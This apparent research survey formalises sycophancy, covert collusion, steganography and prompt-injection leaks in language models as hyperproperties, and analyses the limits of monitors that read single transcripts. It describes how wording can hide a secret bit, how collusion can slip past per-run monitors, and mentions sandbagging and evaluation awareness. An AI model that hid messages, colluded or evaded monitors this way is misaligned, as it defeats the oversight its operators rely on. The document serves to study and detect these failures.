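# Specifying and monitoring sycophancy, collusion and steganography as hyperproperties of language models

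## Requirements on one run and requirements on many runs

A hyperproperty is a requirement on several executions of a system taken together. "The program never deletes a file it does not own" is an ordinary requirement, which anyone with the record of one execution can check. "What visitors see does not depend on the administrator's password" is a hyperproperty, because checking it means comparing executions in which the password differs. The term comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science in which researchers state requirements on programs in mathematical logic and then prove or monitor them. In 2026 several research groups applied the concept to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as e-mail, files and web services.

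We consider three failures of language models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to fit its answers to a user's stated or implied beliefs, often making them less truthful. Collusion is covert coordination between agents towards an end that their operators have not approved. Steganography is the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking text so that outsiders do not notice it exists.

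Sycophancy, steganography and collusion each involve a comparison with something that did not happen. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's claim instead of giving the answer the model would otherwise produce. In one example, a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. The transcript proves only that the model made a mistake, since it might be bad at subtraction. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model got right under a neutral prompt, which requires a second run. Similarly, a text carries a hidden secret if a different secret would have produced a different text, and agents are covertly linked if one of them would have acted differently without the other's signal.

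### Traces and sets of traces

A run is one execution of a model or agent system on one set of inputs, and a trace is the recorded sequence of events of that run. A transcript is a trace that consists of text and tool calls. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, identify a system with the set of all the traces it can produce. (Their traces are infinite. A run that ends counts as repeating its last state for ever, which is a convenience and need not detain us.)

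A trace property is a set of acceptable traces. A system T satisfies the trace property P when every trace of T belongs to P, in symbols T ⊆ P. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, which would also suit an agent, is that the system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single trace with a read followed by a write shows that the system violates this property. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, namely the acceptable systems, and T satisfies the hyperproperty H when T is a member of H. The distinction matters even for ordinary commercial requirements. "The mean response time in each run is under a second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all runs is under a second" is not, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

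Suppose a toy assistant reads an average student essay and answers questions about it with only yes or no. Ana tells the assistant that she wrote the essay, while Ben tells it that his rival wrote it. Both then ask the same two questions.

| Trace | User | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Is this good enough to hand in? | Yes |
| 2 | Ben | Is this good enough to hand in? | No |
| 3 | Ana | Is this under 1,000 words? | Yes |
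| 4 | Ben | Is this under 1,000 words? | Yes |

Because the essay is borderline, a teacher would find nothing wrong with trace 1 and could accept trace 2 on another day. Traces 3 and 4 are correct. If we require that the answer depend only on the essay and the question, not on who is asking, traces 1 and 2 together break that requirement. If we delete either one, the remaining three traces comply, so neither trace violates the requirement by itself.

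No trace property is equivalent to our requirement, and we can prove this for the toy example by counting. The four traces form sixteen sets, including the empty set. Four of these sets contain both trace 1 and trace 2, so our requirement admits the other twelve. A trace property that accepts n of the four traces admits exactly the 2ⁿ sets built from those n traces, so it can admit 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sets, but not twelve.

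### Noninterference and observational determinism

The standard example of a hyperproperty is much older than the term. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted a simple way to state that information does not pass from one group of users to another. They model a computer as a machine that takes commands from users, changes its state and shows each user some output. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence of commands, removing G's commands would not change the output that any member of G′ sees after the sequence. In their example, a file does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting that file do not interfere with a user, the machine will always tell that user that the file does not exist, whatever other people have done to it.

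Noninterference is the requirement that a protected input has no effect on what an observer sees. Security researchers call protected inputs "high" and public ones "low".

Specifying these requirements is harder when a system can respond to the same input in more than one way. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for which of the three it does. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program meets the requirement that the *possible* outputs be independent of the secret. But a program that always outputs the secret violates this requirement, even though the original program could produce every one of its runs. Observational determinism avoids this problem by requiring that any two traces that look the same to a low observer at the start continue to look the same to that observer. If a set of traces meets this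 requirement, so does every subset of it.

Observational determinism is a strict requirement. A program that prints the result of a fair coin toss fails it, although the toss reveals nothing about anybody, and language models that choose their words partly by chance fail for the same reason. The requirement is also too lax in one respect, because any comparison of traces catches only differences that the traces record. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that counts a secret number down to zero and outputs nothing. The program passes, but a person who times it with a stopwatch can learn something about the number.

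Useful systems must also let some protected information through. A password checker has to reveal whether the password was right, and Clarkson and colleagues allow for this by comparing only runs that agree on that fact. The need is greater for agents. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is too strong for an agent that reads untrusted e-mail or web pages, since a useful agent lets what it reads influence what it does. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but whose model ignores any instructions hidden in such material. The real agent passes if it reveals nothing that the reference agent would not also reveal. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, stay closer to classical noninterference. Their scheduling assistant may let its proposals depend on which calendar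 slots are free, but not on *why* a slot is busy, such as a confidential job interview. Objections like Dongol's apply to strict noninterference but not to comparing runs, which both of these alternatives still do.

### Witnesses

For some hyperproperties, no further runs can undo a violation once it has been found. An ordinary safety property forbids some bad thing that can be detected in finite time and that no later event can undo. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea to hyperproperties by letting the bad thing be a finite set of finite traces. A set of traces that together prove a violation is a witness, and a hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation has a witness of at most k traces. In the toy example, traces 1 and 2 are a witness of size two, so the violation stands however well the assistant behaves on further runs. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety, and observational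 determinism is 2-safety.

The number of runs needed to show a violation can be larger. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and each run may output one share. The requirement that the system never output all k shares across its runs is a k-safety property. If the requirement must hold for every k, no fixed number of runs is enough to show every violation, although each violation still has a finite witness. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes a similar case with real agents, in which an attacker asks a model for a script that encrypts files in one conversation and for a page that demands payment in Bitcoin in another. Each request looks harmless alone, but the two together are ransomware. An auditor does not know beforehand how many conversations the witness will contain.

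Clarkson and Schneider also proved that a k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of k copies run side by side. This is why it helps to run a model a second time with one input changed, since a checker can then inspect the two runs as a single object.

A single run cannot violate a requirement of the form "equal inputs give equal outputs". A violation requires two traces with the same input and different outputs. If the log contains only one trace t, then t can only be compared with itself, and its output is the same. Pandey and colleagues call this the singleton fact. It holds however damning t looks to a human reader and however capable the model that reads it. Anyone who concludes from seeing only t that the system broke the requirement is relying on something outside the log, such as a guess about what the system would have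 done for another user.

### Reading a HyperLTL formula

We need a formal language to give such requirements to a computer. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single trace using statements that are true or false at each step, together with operators for time, including **G** ("always") and **F** ("eventually"). The formula `G (a → F b)` means that whenever a is true, b is true at that step or a later one. For example, a could be "a request arrives" and b could be "the system responds".

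An LTL formula has no need to mention which trace it is about, since there is only one. HyperLTL, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced in 2014, gives traces names. The letters π and π′ are trace variables, and `a_π` means that a is true in run π. At the front of each formula stand quantifiers: `∀π` for "for all runs π" and `∃π` for "there is a run π". Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes observational determinism as follows, with l for the low input and o for the output:

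`∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)`

In words, the formula means that for any two runs, which may be the same run, if both begin with the same public input, then they have the same output at every step. The double arrow means that its two sides are both true or both false. In the toy example, l is true when the question is about handing the essay in, and o is true when the answer is yes. With trace 1 as π and trace 2 as π′, the part before the single arrow is true and the part after it is false, so the formula is false of the assistant.

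Other requirements need both quantifiers. Noninference, a relative of noninterference, says that for every run there is a run with the protected input switched off (h is false throughout) in which the low input and the output are the same:

`∀π. ∃π′. G (¬h_π′ ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′))`

The switch from "for all" to "there is" is a quantifier alternation. A log containing a single trace in which h was true at some step violates this formula because the required partner is missing, but the next run may produce that partner. No finite set of traces can therefore show that the system violates noninference, so noninference is not k-safety for any k.

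The operator **G** compares two runs step by step, matching the first step of one with the first step of the other, and so on. This works well for circuits and protocols but poorly for prose, because the same judgement may take nine words in one run and thirty in another. Anyone writing such a formula for a language model must therefore first decide which part of the answer to compare.

### From computer security to agents

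Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term in *Hyperproperties*, a 2008 Cornell technical report, and the full journal paper followed in 2010. It defined hyperproperties but gave no logic for writing them, which HyperLTL provided four years later. Finkbeiner points out that engineers had studied hyperproperties long before under other names. One example is robustness, which requires that a small disturbance not push a system far from its expected course. Checking robustness requires comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. Tools for HyperLTL are still being developed. *OmegaHyper* (2026), which presents one such checker, notes that most published benchmarks have at most one quantifier alternation.

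Most work on agents has considered single runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic dominates the literature on specifying what agents may do, and the survey itself treats a plan as one finite sequence of actions. Relational requirements, which compare runs, appeared in several lines of work in 2026. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for programs that call language models. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) classifies three concerns of AI oversight as 2-safety: leaks between customers of a shared service, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested.

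How new this was can be judged from an essay of the same autumn. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, list 21 example specifications for agents, each with a suitable logic and a mark for whether they had met it in related work. Ten of the 21 they had. A selection:

| Requirement | Logic | Met in related work? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a resource only if the agent owns it | LTL | Yes |
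| Retrieve an order only after authenticating the customer | LTL | Yes |
| Send nothing outside that derives from a source labelled confidential | Information-flow types or logics | Yes |
| Output does not depend on content from a source marked as possible junk | HyperLTL or similar | No, but a natural extension |
| Secret input and visible output share at most n bits | First-order logic with arithmetic | No, but a natural extension |
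| Cooperating subagents both know the plan they share | Epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge) | Speculative |

The similar-looking rows on confidential and junk sources differ in how many runs a monitor needs. A monitor can enforce the rule about confidential sources within one run by labeling the data and tracking the label. As Pandey and colleagues explain, this raises some false alarms and misses cases where a secret steers a decision without anything being copied, as in a program that outputs 1 if the secret is zero and 0 otherwise. The rule about junk sources also covers steering, and checking it requires a second run with different junk.

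Barke and Murali present their table as a set of examples, not a complete list, and claim only that they had not found the HyperLTL row verbatim elsewhere. *The LLMbda Calculus*, which contains a closely related theorem, had appeared in February. Still, the table does not include sycophancy or collusion, and its closest entry to steganography is the limit on shared bits.

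## Writing the failures as formulas

HyperLTL can express sycophancy and collusion as well, and one pattern is enough for most of the failures. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give it as a template in which two inputs that stand in some relation R must produce outputs that stand in some relation S. A pair of runs scores 0 if it fits the template and −1 if it does not, and developers can train a model to raise that score. Christakis (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, had already presented the first specification language for such requirements on learned models. One example is that if a bank's credit model denies a person a loan and the person's income then falls, the model should still deny the loan.

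### Who asks, what they think and how they put it

Suppose we split what an assistant receives into four parts: the content c (the question and any material, such as an essay), the user u, the opinion b that the user states, and the wording w of the question. The output is o, and α(o) is the part of the output that we compare, here the verdict. We write `c_π = c_π′` when runs π and π′ have the same content. The requirement that the verdict not depend on who is asking is then:

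`∀π. ∀π′. (c_π = c_π′ ∧ b_π = b_π′ ∧ w_π = w_π′) → α(o_π) = α(o_π′)`

In words, any two runs with the same content, stated opinion and wording must have the same verdict. The user u does not appear on the left side of the formula, so the two runs may have different users. The runs of Ana and Ben, who got different verdicts on the same essay, show that the toy assistant violates the formula.

For dependence on the user's opinion, we put u back on the left and take b out:

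`∀π. ∀π′. (c_π = c_π′ ∧ u_π = u_π′ ∧ w_π = w_π′) → α(o_π) = α(o_π′)`

Now the same person asks the same question about the same essay, once adding "I think it's brilliant" and once "I think it's dreadful", and the verdict must stay the same. Pres and colleagues define sycophancy in nearly this way, as a change in the meaning of the answer between two inputs that mean the same but reveal different preferences. For inconsistency under paraphrase, we leave out w instead:

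`∀π. ∀π′. (c_π = c_π′ ∧ u_π = u_π′ ∧ b_π = b_π′) → α(o_π) = α(o_π′)`

Here two differently worded questions count as having the same content, and a person or another model has to judge that they do before any formula can be applied.

Dropping u, b and w together would give one stronger formula, but we could not tell from a violation which of them had changed the verdict. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, tested several kinds of user pressure, each in several wordings. On a log-odds scale, the rate of sycophancy varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between wordings of the same kind. Pressure mattered more than wording, but a tester who changed both together would misattribute part of the effect.

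All three formulas assume that the model gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same input. For a model that answers partly at random, we would have to compare the distributions of its verdicts.

The opinion formula is also broader than the usual meaning of sycophancy, because it forbids a model to move *away* from the user's opinion as well as towards it. The sycophancy score in *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), by contrast, is positive for a model that follows the user and negative for a contrarian. To forbid only the following, we can borrow the shape of the loan example. Let `b_π < b_π′` mean that the user thinks better of the essay in run π′ than in run π, and order the verdicts in the same way:

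`∀π. ∀π′. (c_π = c_π′ ∧ u_π = u_π′ ∧ w_π = w_π′ ∧ b_π < b_π′) → ¬(α(o_π) < α(o_π′))`

A user who thinks better of the essay must not get a better verdict for that reason. A contrarian assistant satisfies this formula but violates the one with the equals sign. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to decide whether contrariness is also a fault.

### The permitted view and the projection

What stands on the left of each formula is the part of the input on which the output may depend. We call this the permitted view and write it as a function D of the whole input x. The part of the output that we compare is the projection α. With these two names, the formulas that compare verdicts for equality become one:

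`∀π. ∀π′. D(x_π) = D(x_π′) → α(o_π) = α(o_π′)`

Pandey and colleagues use this form for what they call the purpose of an agent. They separate the public inputs l, such as the declared task, from the sensitive context h, which the agent may read but not freely disclose:

`∀π. ∀π′. (l_π = l_π′ ∧ D(h_π) = D(h_π′)) → α(o_π) = α(o_π′)`

Two runs that agree on the public inputs, and on everything in the context that the purpose authorises, must agree on what they disclose. (The password formula of Clarkson and colleagues has the same structure, with D reduced to a single fact.)

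In their scheduling example, D keeps whether each slot is free or busy and drops the reasons. The projection α keeps the slots offered, any reason or label attached to them, the level of detail and the recipient. Suppose the same slots are free in two runs. In one, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, that busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own because the slot is free, but the two runs agree on D and differ on α, so together they violate the formula. The violation does not establish a motive, since Pandey and colleagues note that the difference could come from a harmless tie-break, an adversary's choice or an injected instruction.

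Most of the difficulty in specifying these failures is in choosing D and α. If D leaves out everything about the user, a cooking assistant that gives a peanut-free recipe to a user with an allergy violates the formula, because it would have given someone else a recipe with peanuts. An assistant that explains a diagnosis differently to a doctor and to a child also violates it. If D contains the entire input, the formula compares only runs with identical inputs, so any deterministic assistant satisfies it, however sycophantic.

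No simple rule separates the two cases, because what users write about themselves is often evidence. D should drop an opinion such as "I think the bridge is safe" but keep a report such as "I looked at the cable and it has rusted through", which a sensible assistant should take into account. "I'm a structural engineer and I think the bridge is safe" has elements of both, and two reasonable people could write different Ds for it. We can sometimes avoid the problem by adjusting α. If an assistant may speak more gently to a child but must not inflate the mark, α can keep the mark and drop the tone, and D need not mention the child's age.

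The projection α can also be too coarse. If it maps every output to the same value, the right side of the formula is always true, so every system satisfies the formula, including an assistant that e-mails the reason for each appointment to everybody. Pandey and colleagues proved that the formula restricts anything only if there are two traces with the same public inputs and the same permitted view but different projected outputs. They take D and α from the policy that governs the agent, and they concede that writing the pair for realistic tasks can take substantial human judgement.

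An α that keeps too much detail produces false alarms. Pandey and colleagues got one when they audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent, holding the free slots fixed and changing only the hidden reason. Their first analysis found a statistically significant covert signal that was stable across random seeds. When they read the raw outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions, and that their software had counted an incidental difference in one word. They found no leak in 80 episodes when they used the α that the policy called for.

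Xu measured the trade-off by using language models as monitors that looked at pairs of replies to the same request. Monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When Xu told the monitors to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

Xu also derives a formula for the trade-off. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations a monitor catches and the share of clean cases it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Let P be the share of leaks that fall in α, the parts of the reply that the monitor compares, and let β be the probability that none of those parts varies harmlessly between two runs. If the monitor blocks on any difference in α, and each part varies independently, its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + Pβ). Suppose one part of the reply carries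 60% of leaks and never varies harmlessly. Comparing only that part gives ½(1 + 0.6), or 80%. A second part carries the other 40%. If it varies harmlessly half the time, adding it to α lowers balanced accuracy to ½(1 + 0.5), or 75%. If it varies harmlessly only one time in ten, adding it gives 95%. Broadening α therefore helps only when the added parts are stable enough for Pβ to rise.

### Messages that depend on private state

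Steganography fits the same pattern. Let s be the private state of an agent, such as a key or a confidential file, and let x now stand for everything else that the agent receives. The agent's text carries nothing about s if:

`∀π. ∀π′. (x_π = x_π′) → α(o_π) = α(o_π′)`

Here, `s` is the part that may differ. If the task legitimately uses some of the private state, we add `D(s_π) = D(s_π′)` on the left, as in the calendar example.

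The projection α has to be quite different from the one for sycophancy because it must keep the exact wording. An agent could begin a report with "However" when a secret bit is 1 and with "But" when it is 0, and the two reports would mean the same. An α that kept only the verdict or the meaning would lose the hidden message. However, wording also varies the most between harmless runs. Even a real violation proves only that the text depends on the secret, not that anybody planned the dependence or can decode it.

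Sometimes a small leak is tolerable. Clarkson and colleagues give a formula for a limit of n bits, for a deterministic program whose secret is equally likely to take any of its values. In our notation, with N = 2ⁿ:

`¬∃π₀. … ∃π_N. (all the runs have the same x) ∧ (no two of them have the same α(o))`

To limit a leak to n bits, we require that no 2ⁿ + 1 runs have the same open input and outputs that all differ, because an observer who can see at most 2ⁿ different outputs learns at most n bits. With n = 0, any two runs with the same open input and different outputs are a violation, as in the earlier formula. With a limit of ten bits, it takes 1,025 runs to show a violation.

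### One agent's plan and another agent's actions

Suppose agents A and B set prices for two competing shops, and their operators let them see only each other's public price lists. Let p be A's private plan, let m be everything that passes through the permitted channel, and let a be B's action. We want to specify that p influences a only through m. The two-run pattern would require a to be the same in any two runs with the same m. But B may choose partly at random, and would then violate this requirement without having received any signal.

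Generalised noninterference is a version of noninterference for systems that can respond to the same input in several ways. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) words it as the requirement that whatever an outsider observes be compatible with any sequence of protected inputs. Finkbeiner writes it with three runs. For any runs π and π′ there is a run π″ that combines the protected input of π with the public input and output of π′. We cannot copy this directly, because it would require every plan to be compatible with every price list. A's price list normally follows from A's plan, so many combinations cannot occur even when both agents are honest. *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) uses a version that compares only runs with the same public input, and this is the version we need:

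`∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. (m_π = m_π′) → (p_π″ = p_π ∧ m_π″ = m_π′ ∧ a_π″ = a_π′)`

In words, for any two runs π and π′ in which the same information m passed through the permitted channel, there must be a run in which A has the same plan as in π, while the channel and B's action are as in π′. An observer who knows m and sees B's action can then never rule out a plan that m left open.

Suppose that a system can produce only two runs, and that the public prices are the same in both. In the first, A plans to keep its price and B keeps its own. In the second, A plans to raise its price on Friday and B raises its price that day. The system violates the formula because B never raises its price when A plans to keep its own. But as with noninference, a log that contains only these two runs does not prove a violation, because the missing combination may appear in a later run. Generalised noninterference is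 therefore not k-safety for any k, as Clarkson and Schneider show. A violation has the form "there are two runs such that no third run combines them". *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023), which presents a logic for proving facts about programs, points out that earlier logics of its family could not prove statements of that form. To prove one, we have to reason about every run that the system could produce.

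Another weakness of the formula is that it detects only links strong enough to make some action impossible. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) explains generalised noninterference as requiring that the system's freedom of choice be enough to explain its output. If B raises its price in 99% of runs when A plans a rise and in 1% of runs otherwise, every combination of A's plan and B's price occurs, so the system passes. A language model that gives some small probability to almost any text will pass for the same reason.

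An operator who can rerun B with the same random seed can do better by changing A's plan, keeping the seed and the permitted information the same, and requiring B's action to stay the same. This is again a two-run formula, with the seed in D. Either way, someone must decide what m contains. If m is the full text of the messages between two agents, a code hidden in their wording counts as permitted. To forbid such codes, m must contain only what the messages openly state.

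### Comparing an agent with a reference agent

Writing D for every task is laborious, and Dongol lets the reference agent, whose model ignores injected instructions, take its place. This approach, relative security, comes from research on processors that execute instructions ahead of time. Both agents run under the same monitor, which allows or denies each call to a tool. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same input, the secrets differ, and the attacker sees different things. The requirement is:

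`∀π₁. ∀π₂. leak(π₁, π₂) → ∃ρ₁. ∃ρ₂. leak(ρ₁, ρ₂)`

The runs π₁ and π₂ come from the real agent, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ come from the reference agent with the same secrets and initial memory. If an attacker can tell any two secrets apart through the real agent, there must be some input that would have let the attacker tell them apart through the reference agent.

Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an e-mail that doesn't request a meeting but contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. Noninterference fails, and the agent has exceeded its authority. But relative security holds, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. Now suppose the agent also holds a private reset code from another task, and it obeys an injected instruction to include the code. Relative security fails, because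 the reference agent never sends the code, whatever e-mail it receives.

Permitted views still have a role in this approach. Dongol proves that if the reference agent discloses at most some function δ of the secrets, then so does any agent that is secure relative to it. Here δ serves the same purpose as D, but we can check it on the reference agent, where injected instructions have no effect.

One of Dongol's examples shows that an agent can satisfy the definition while leaking far more than its reference. The reference agent reads one guess from the attacker and replies whether it equals the secret, which reveals a single bit per run. Because of an injected instruction, the real agent sends the whole secret. It still passes, because the attacker could have used the reference to tell any two secrets apart by guessing one of them. A stricter version, in which the reference's input may not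 depend on the secrets, rules this out. A monitor that denies every call also passes, so developers must check separately that the agent still does its job. The framework excludes systems of several agents. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan from which to build a reference. It can therefore replace D for some leaks of private data, but not for collusion.

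### Failures that need one run, and failures that no number of runs can prove

Some instances of sycophancy or collusion can be detected without comparing runs. If a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, a checker with the right answer needs only that transcript. "Never confirm a false claim" is therefore a trace property. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) identifies the sentences in the written reasoning of four small models where the model commits to a user's wrong suggestion, and detects them from the model's internal activations with 74–85% accuracy. We need a second run only if we want to know *why* the model was wrong.

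Similarly, if one pricing agent writes to another "let's both charge 100 from Friday", anyone who reads the messages can see the agreement. Even if each agent keeps its own log, the two logs record a single run. Clarkson and Schneider combine several systems into one whose traces record the state of every system at each step. "No agent proposes a common price" is then an ordinary trace property of the combined system. Specifying collusion calls for a hyperproperty when the agents hide the agreement or never put it into words.

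Many claims about models concern rates, such as "the model gives in to fewer than 1% of false claims". No particular run or pair of runs violates such a requirement. Clarkson and Schneider's limit on mean response time over all runs is similar. Even if the runs so far have been slow, enough fast ones would bring the mean down, so no finite log can show whether the limit is met. A plain set of traces also doesn't record how often each run occurs. A rate is a property of a probability distribution, and we can only estimate it from samples. The same is true of a difference in rates, such as how much more often a model agrees when the user leans one way than the other.

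The table below classifies the failures, including the forbidden task that an attacker splits across several conversations, as in the ransomware example. A replay is a new run of the system with one chosen input changed and the rest held fixed. A monitor can skip a replay listed in the table if its log already contains suitable runs. Logs will more often contain suitable runs for paraphrases of common questions than for private states, which seldom recur with everything else equal.

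| Failure | Runs needed to prove a violation | Quantifier pattern | Replay needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a claim known to be false | 1 | ∀ | No |
| Readable agreement to collude | 1 (the joint log) | ∀ | No |
| Verdict depends on who asks | 2 | ∀∀ | Yes |
| Verdict depends on the user's stated opinion | 2 | ∀∀ | Yes |
| Verdict changes under paraphrase | 2 | ∀∀ | Yes |
| Message depends on private state | 2 | ∀∀ | Yes |
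| Message reveals more than n bits of private state | 2ⁿ + 1 | ∀ … ∀ | Yes |
| Forbidden job split over several conversations | As many as the job has parts | ∀ … ∀ | No |
| A's private plan influences B outside the permitted channel | No finite number | ∀∀∃ | Yes, but replays alone cannot prove it |
| Agent leaks what its reference agent does not | 2, plus a proof about all runs of the reference | ∀∀∃∃ | Yes |
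| Rate of a failure is too high | No finite number; samples give an estimate | None: a statement about a distribution | Only if each case needs a comparison |

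## What a monitor of single transcripts can detect

Safeguards for agents usually read one run at a time. Pandey and colleagues reviewed the published designs of six such safeguards, from prompts that ask a person to approve each tool call to systems that label and track confidential data, and found that none compares two runs. Monitors of this kind can still catch a lot, including violations that build up over a run. In 22 of 60 runs in one of their experiments, an agent managing a calendar disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. A guard that kept a running total within each run reduced the violations to 0 of 60 and blocked no harmless runs. But a running total can't detect a violation that consists of a difference between two runs.

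### Monitors that never raise a false alarm

The purpose formula requires any two runs with the same public inputs and the same permitted view to disclose the same thing. Suppose a monitor reads one trace and either accepts it or raises an alarm. We call an alarm false if the system that produced the trace satisfies the formula. Pandey and colleagues proved that if such a monitor never raises a false alarm, it never detects a violation either. The proof is short:

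1. Take any trace t, and consider a system that can produce t and nothing else.
2. This system satisfies the formula, since a single run cannot violate it (the singleton fact).
3. An alarm on t would therefore be false for this system. The monitor sees only t, so it cannot tell this system from any other that produces t, and it must always accept t.
4. Since t could be any trace, the monitor accepts everything.

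In the scheduling example, the assistant offers slot 11 because another slot holds a confidential interview. A monitor that flags this offer would also flag the same offer from an assistant that offers slot 11 to everybody, whatever is in the calendar. Using a more capable monitor or a different D or α does not solve this problem.

The theorem sets a high standard because the monitor must be right about every conceivable compliant system, including some that nobody would build. If we tolerate false alarms, we can catch violations from single runs. For example, a monitor can catch every violation by blocking all messages once the agent has read anything confidential, but this also blocks most of the agent's useful work. Pandey and colleagues conclude that detecting these violations requires accepting false alarms, auditing the agent offline in several contexts, or comparing runs during operation.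 Developers can also prevent violations without detecting them if they show a copy of the agent only the permitted view and let that copy write each message. This requires an extra run, and the copy cannot use anything helpful in the rest of the context.

An agent that answers partly at random meets the requirement if its disclosure is statistically independent of the unauthorised context, given the public inputs and the permitted view. Pandey and colleagues proved that no monitor that sees only these inputs, this view and the disclosure from a single run can decide this correctly for every agent. Any disclosure could have come from an agent that chose it at random or from one that chose it because of the unauthorised context. The monitor sees the same thing in both cases, so it misjudges one of the two agents whether or not it raises an alarm.

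Collecting runs from different contexts solves only part of this problem, by letting the monitor observe whether disclosures vary with the secret. For any finite number of runs, some leaking agent is so similar to a harmless one that the sample cannot reliably distinguish them. For agents that answer at random, comparing runs can therefore give statistical evidence about whether an agent leaks but cannot prove it.

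### Nine judges, shown one run and then two

Pandey and colleagues also gave the scheduling violation to nine language models acting as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge first screened the two runs one step at a time, as a guard on tool calls would. The ten scenarios had different slots, hidden reasons and wordings, and each judge saw every scenario three times. The table counts the trials in which a judge blocked at least one step or, in the last row, flagged the pair.

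| What the judge saw | Trials in which it objected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The violation, one step at a time | 0 for eight judges, 3 for Kimi K2.6 |
| A harmless control, one step at a time | 0 for seven judges, 1 for Kimi K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| An openly forbidden forwarding of data | 30 for all nine |
| The violation, both runs together | 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama 4 Maverick |

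The forbidden forwarding shows that the judges were willing to block actions. Kimi objected to the violation three times and to the control once, which is too small a difference to count as detection. Llama's 17 objections show that a judge can see both runs and still miss the difference between them.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because Pandey and colleagues give no figure for harmless pairs. We cannot tell how much of the perfect score comes from judges that would flag almost any pair. Settling this requires an experiment that counts both misses and false alarms.

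### An upper limit on accuracy

Xu counts both kinds of error and asks how accurate a monitor of single transcripts can be when it may make either. In Xu's setting, an assistant serves several customers from shared memory. A customer asks for a personal detail, such as the delivery address on file. The assistant states that customer's address in a clean run and someone else's in a leaking run.

Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from leaking runs. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript can come from both.

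Now let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. The monitor passes a share P₀(A) of clean runs and catches a share 1 − P₁(A) of leaks. Its balanced accuracy is then:

½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½TV

The last step holds because "the transcript is in A" is an event, and no event's probability can differ by more than TV between clean runs and leaks. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly those transcripts that are more likely in a clean run than in a leak. A monitor that decides partly at random cannot beat the limit, because it is a mixture of deterministic monitors. Statisticians have long known this inequality, as Xu acknowledges, but using it as a standard for judging monitors is new.

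If TV is 0, no monitor can beat 50%. If TV is 1, a perfect monitor exists. Suppose instead that 40% of leaks put the wrong kind of value in the reply, such as a blood group in "your delivery address is O+", and the other 60% look the same as clean replies. TV is then 0.4 and the limit is 70%. A monitor reaches this limit by blocking only the replies with the wrong kind of value, which catches 40% of leaks and passes every clean run. Blocking more would lower the score. For example, if the monitor also blocked half of the ordinary-looking replies, it would catch another 30% of leaks but stop 50% of clean runs.

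This monitor catches leaks without any false alarms here, but it would raise one on an assistant that tells every customer that their address is O+. Such an assistant is useless, but it satisfies the formula because its answers do not depend on anybody's private data. The monitor is therefore consistent with the theorem, which covers all conceivable systems. TV describes one particular clean system and one particular leaking one, so the theorem alone does not determine what TV is in practice.

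### Where the accuracy goes

Xu calls the distance between this limit and a monitor's actual score the oversight gap. Measuring it requires knowing TV, so Xu built a benchmark that sets TV by construction. The benchmark has 40 kinds of personal detail, each with a list of four interchangeable values. Software draws two different values from a list and flips a fair coin to decide which belongs to the customer and which to a stranger. A clean transcript contains the customer's value, and a leaking one contains the stranger's. The coin flip makes every value equally likely in clean and leaking transcripts, so TV is exactly 0. To raise TV, the software sometimes takes the stranger's value from the list for a different detail. No value is on two lists, so such a transcript can only be a leak. If this happens in 40% of leaks, TV is exactly 0.4.

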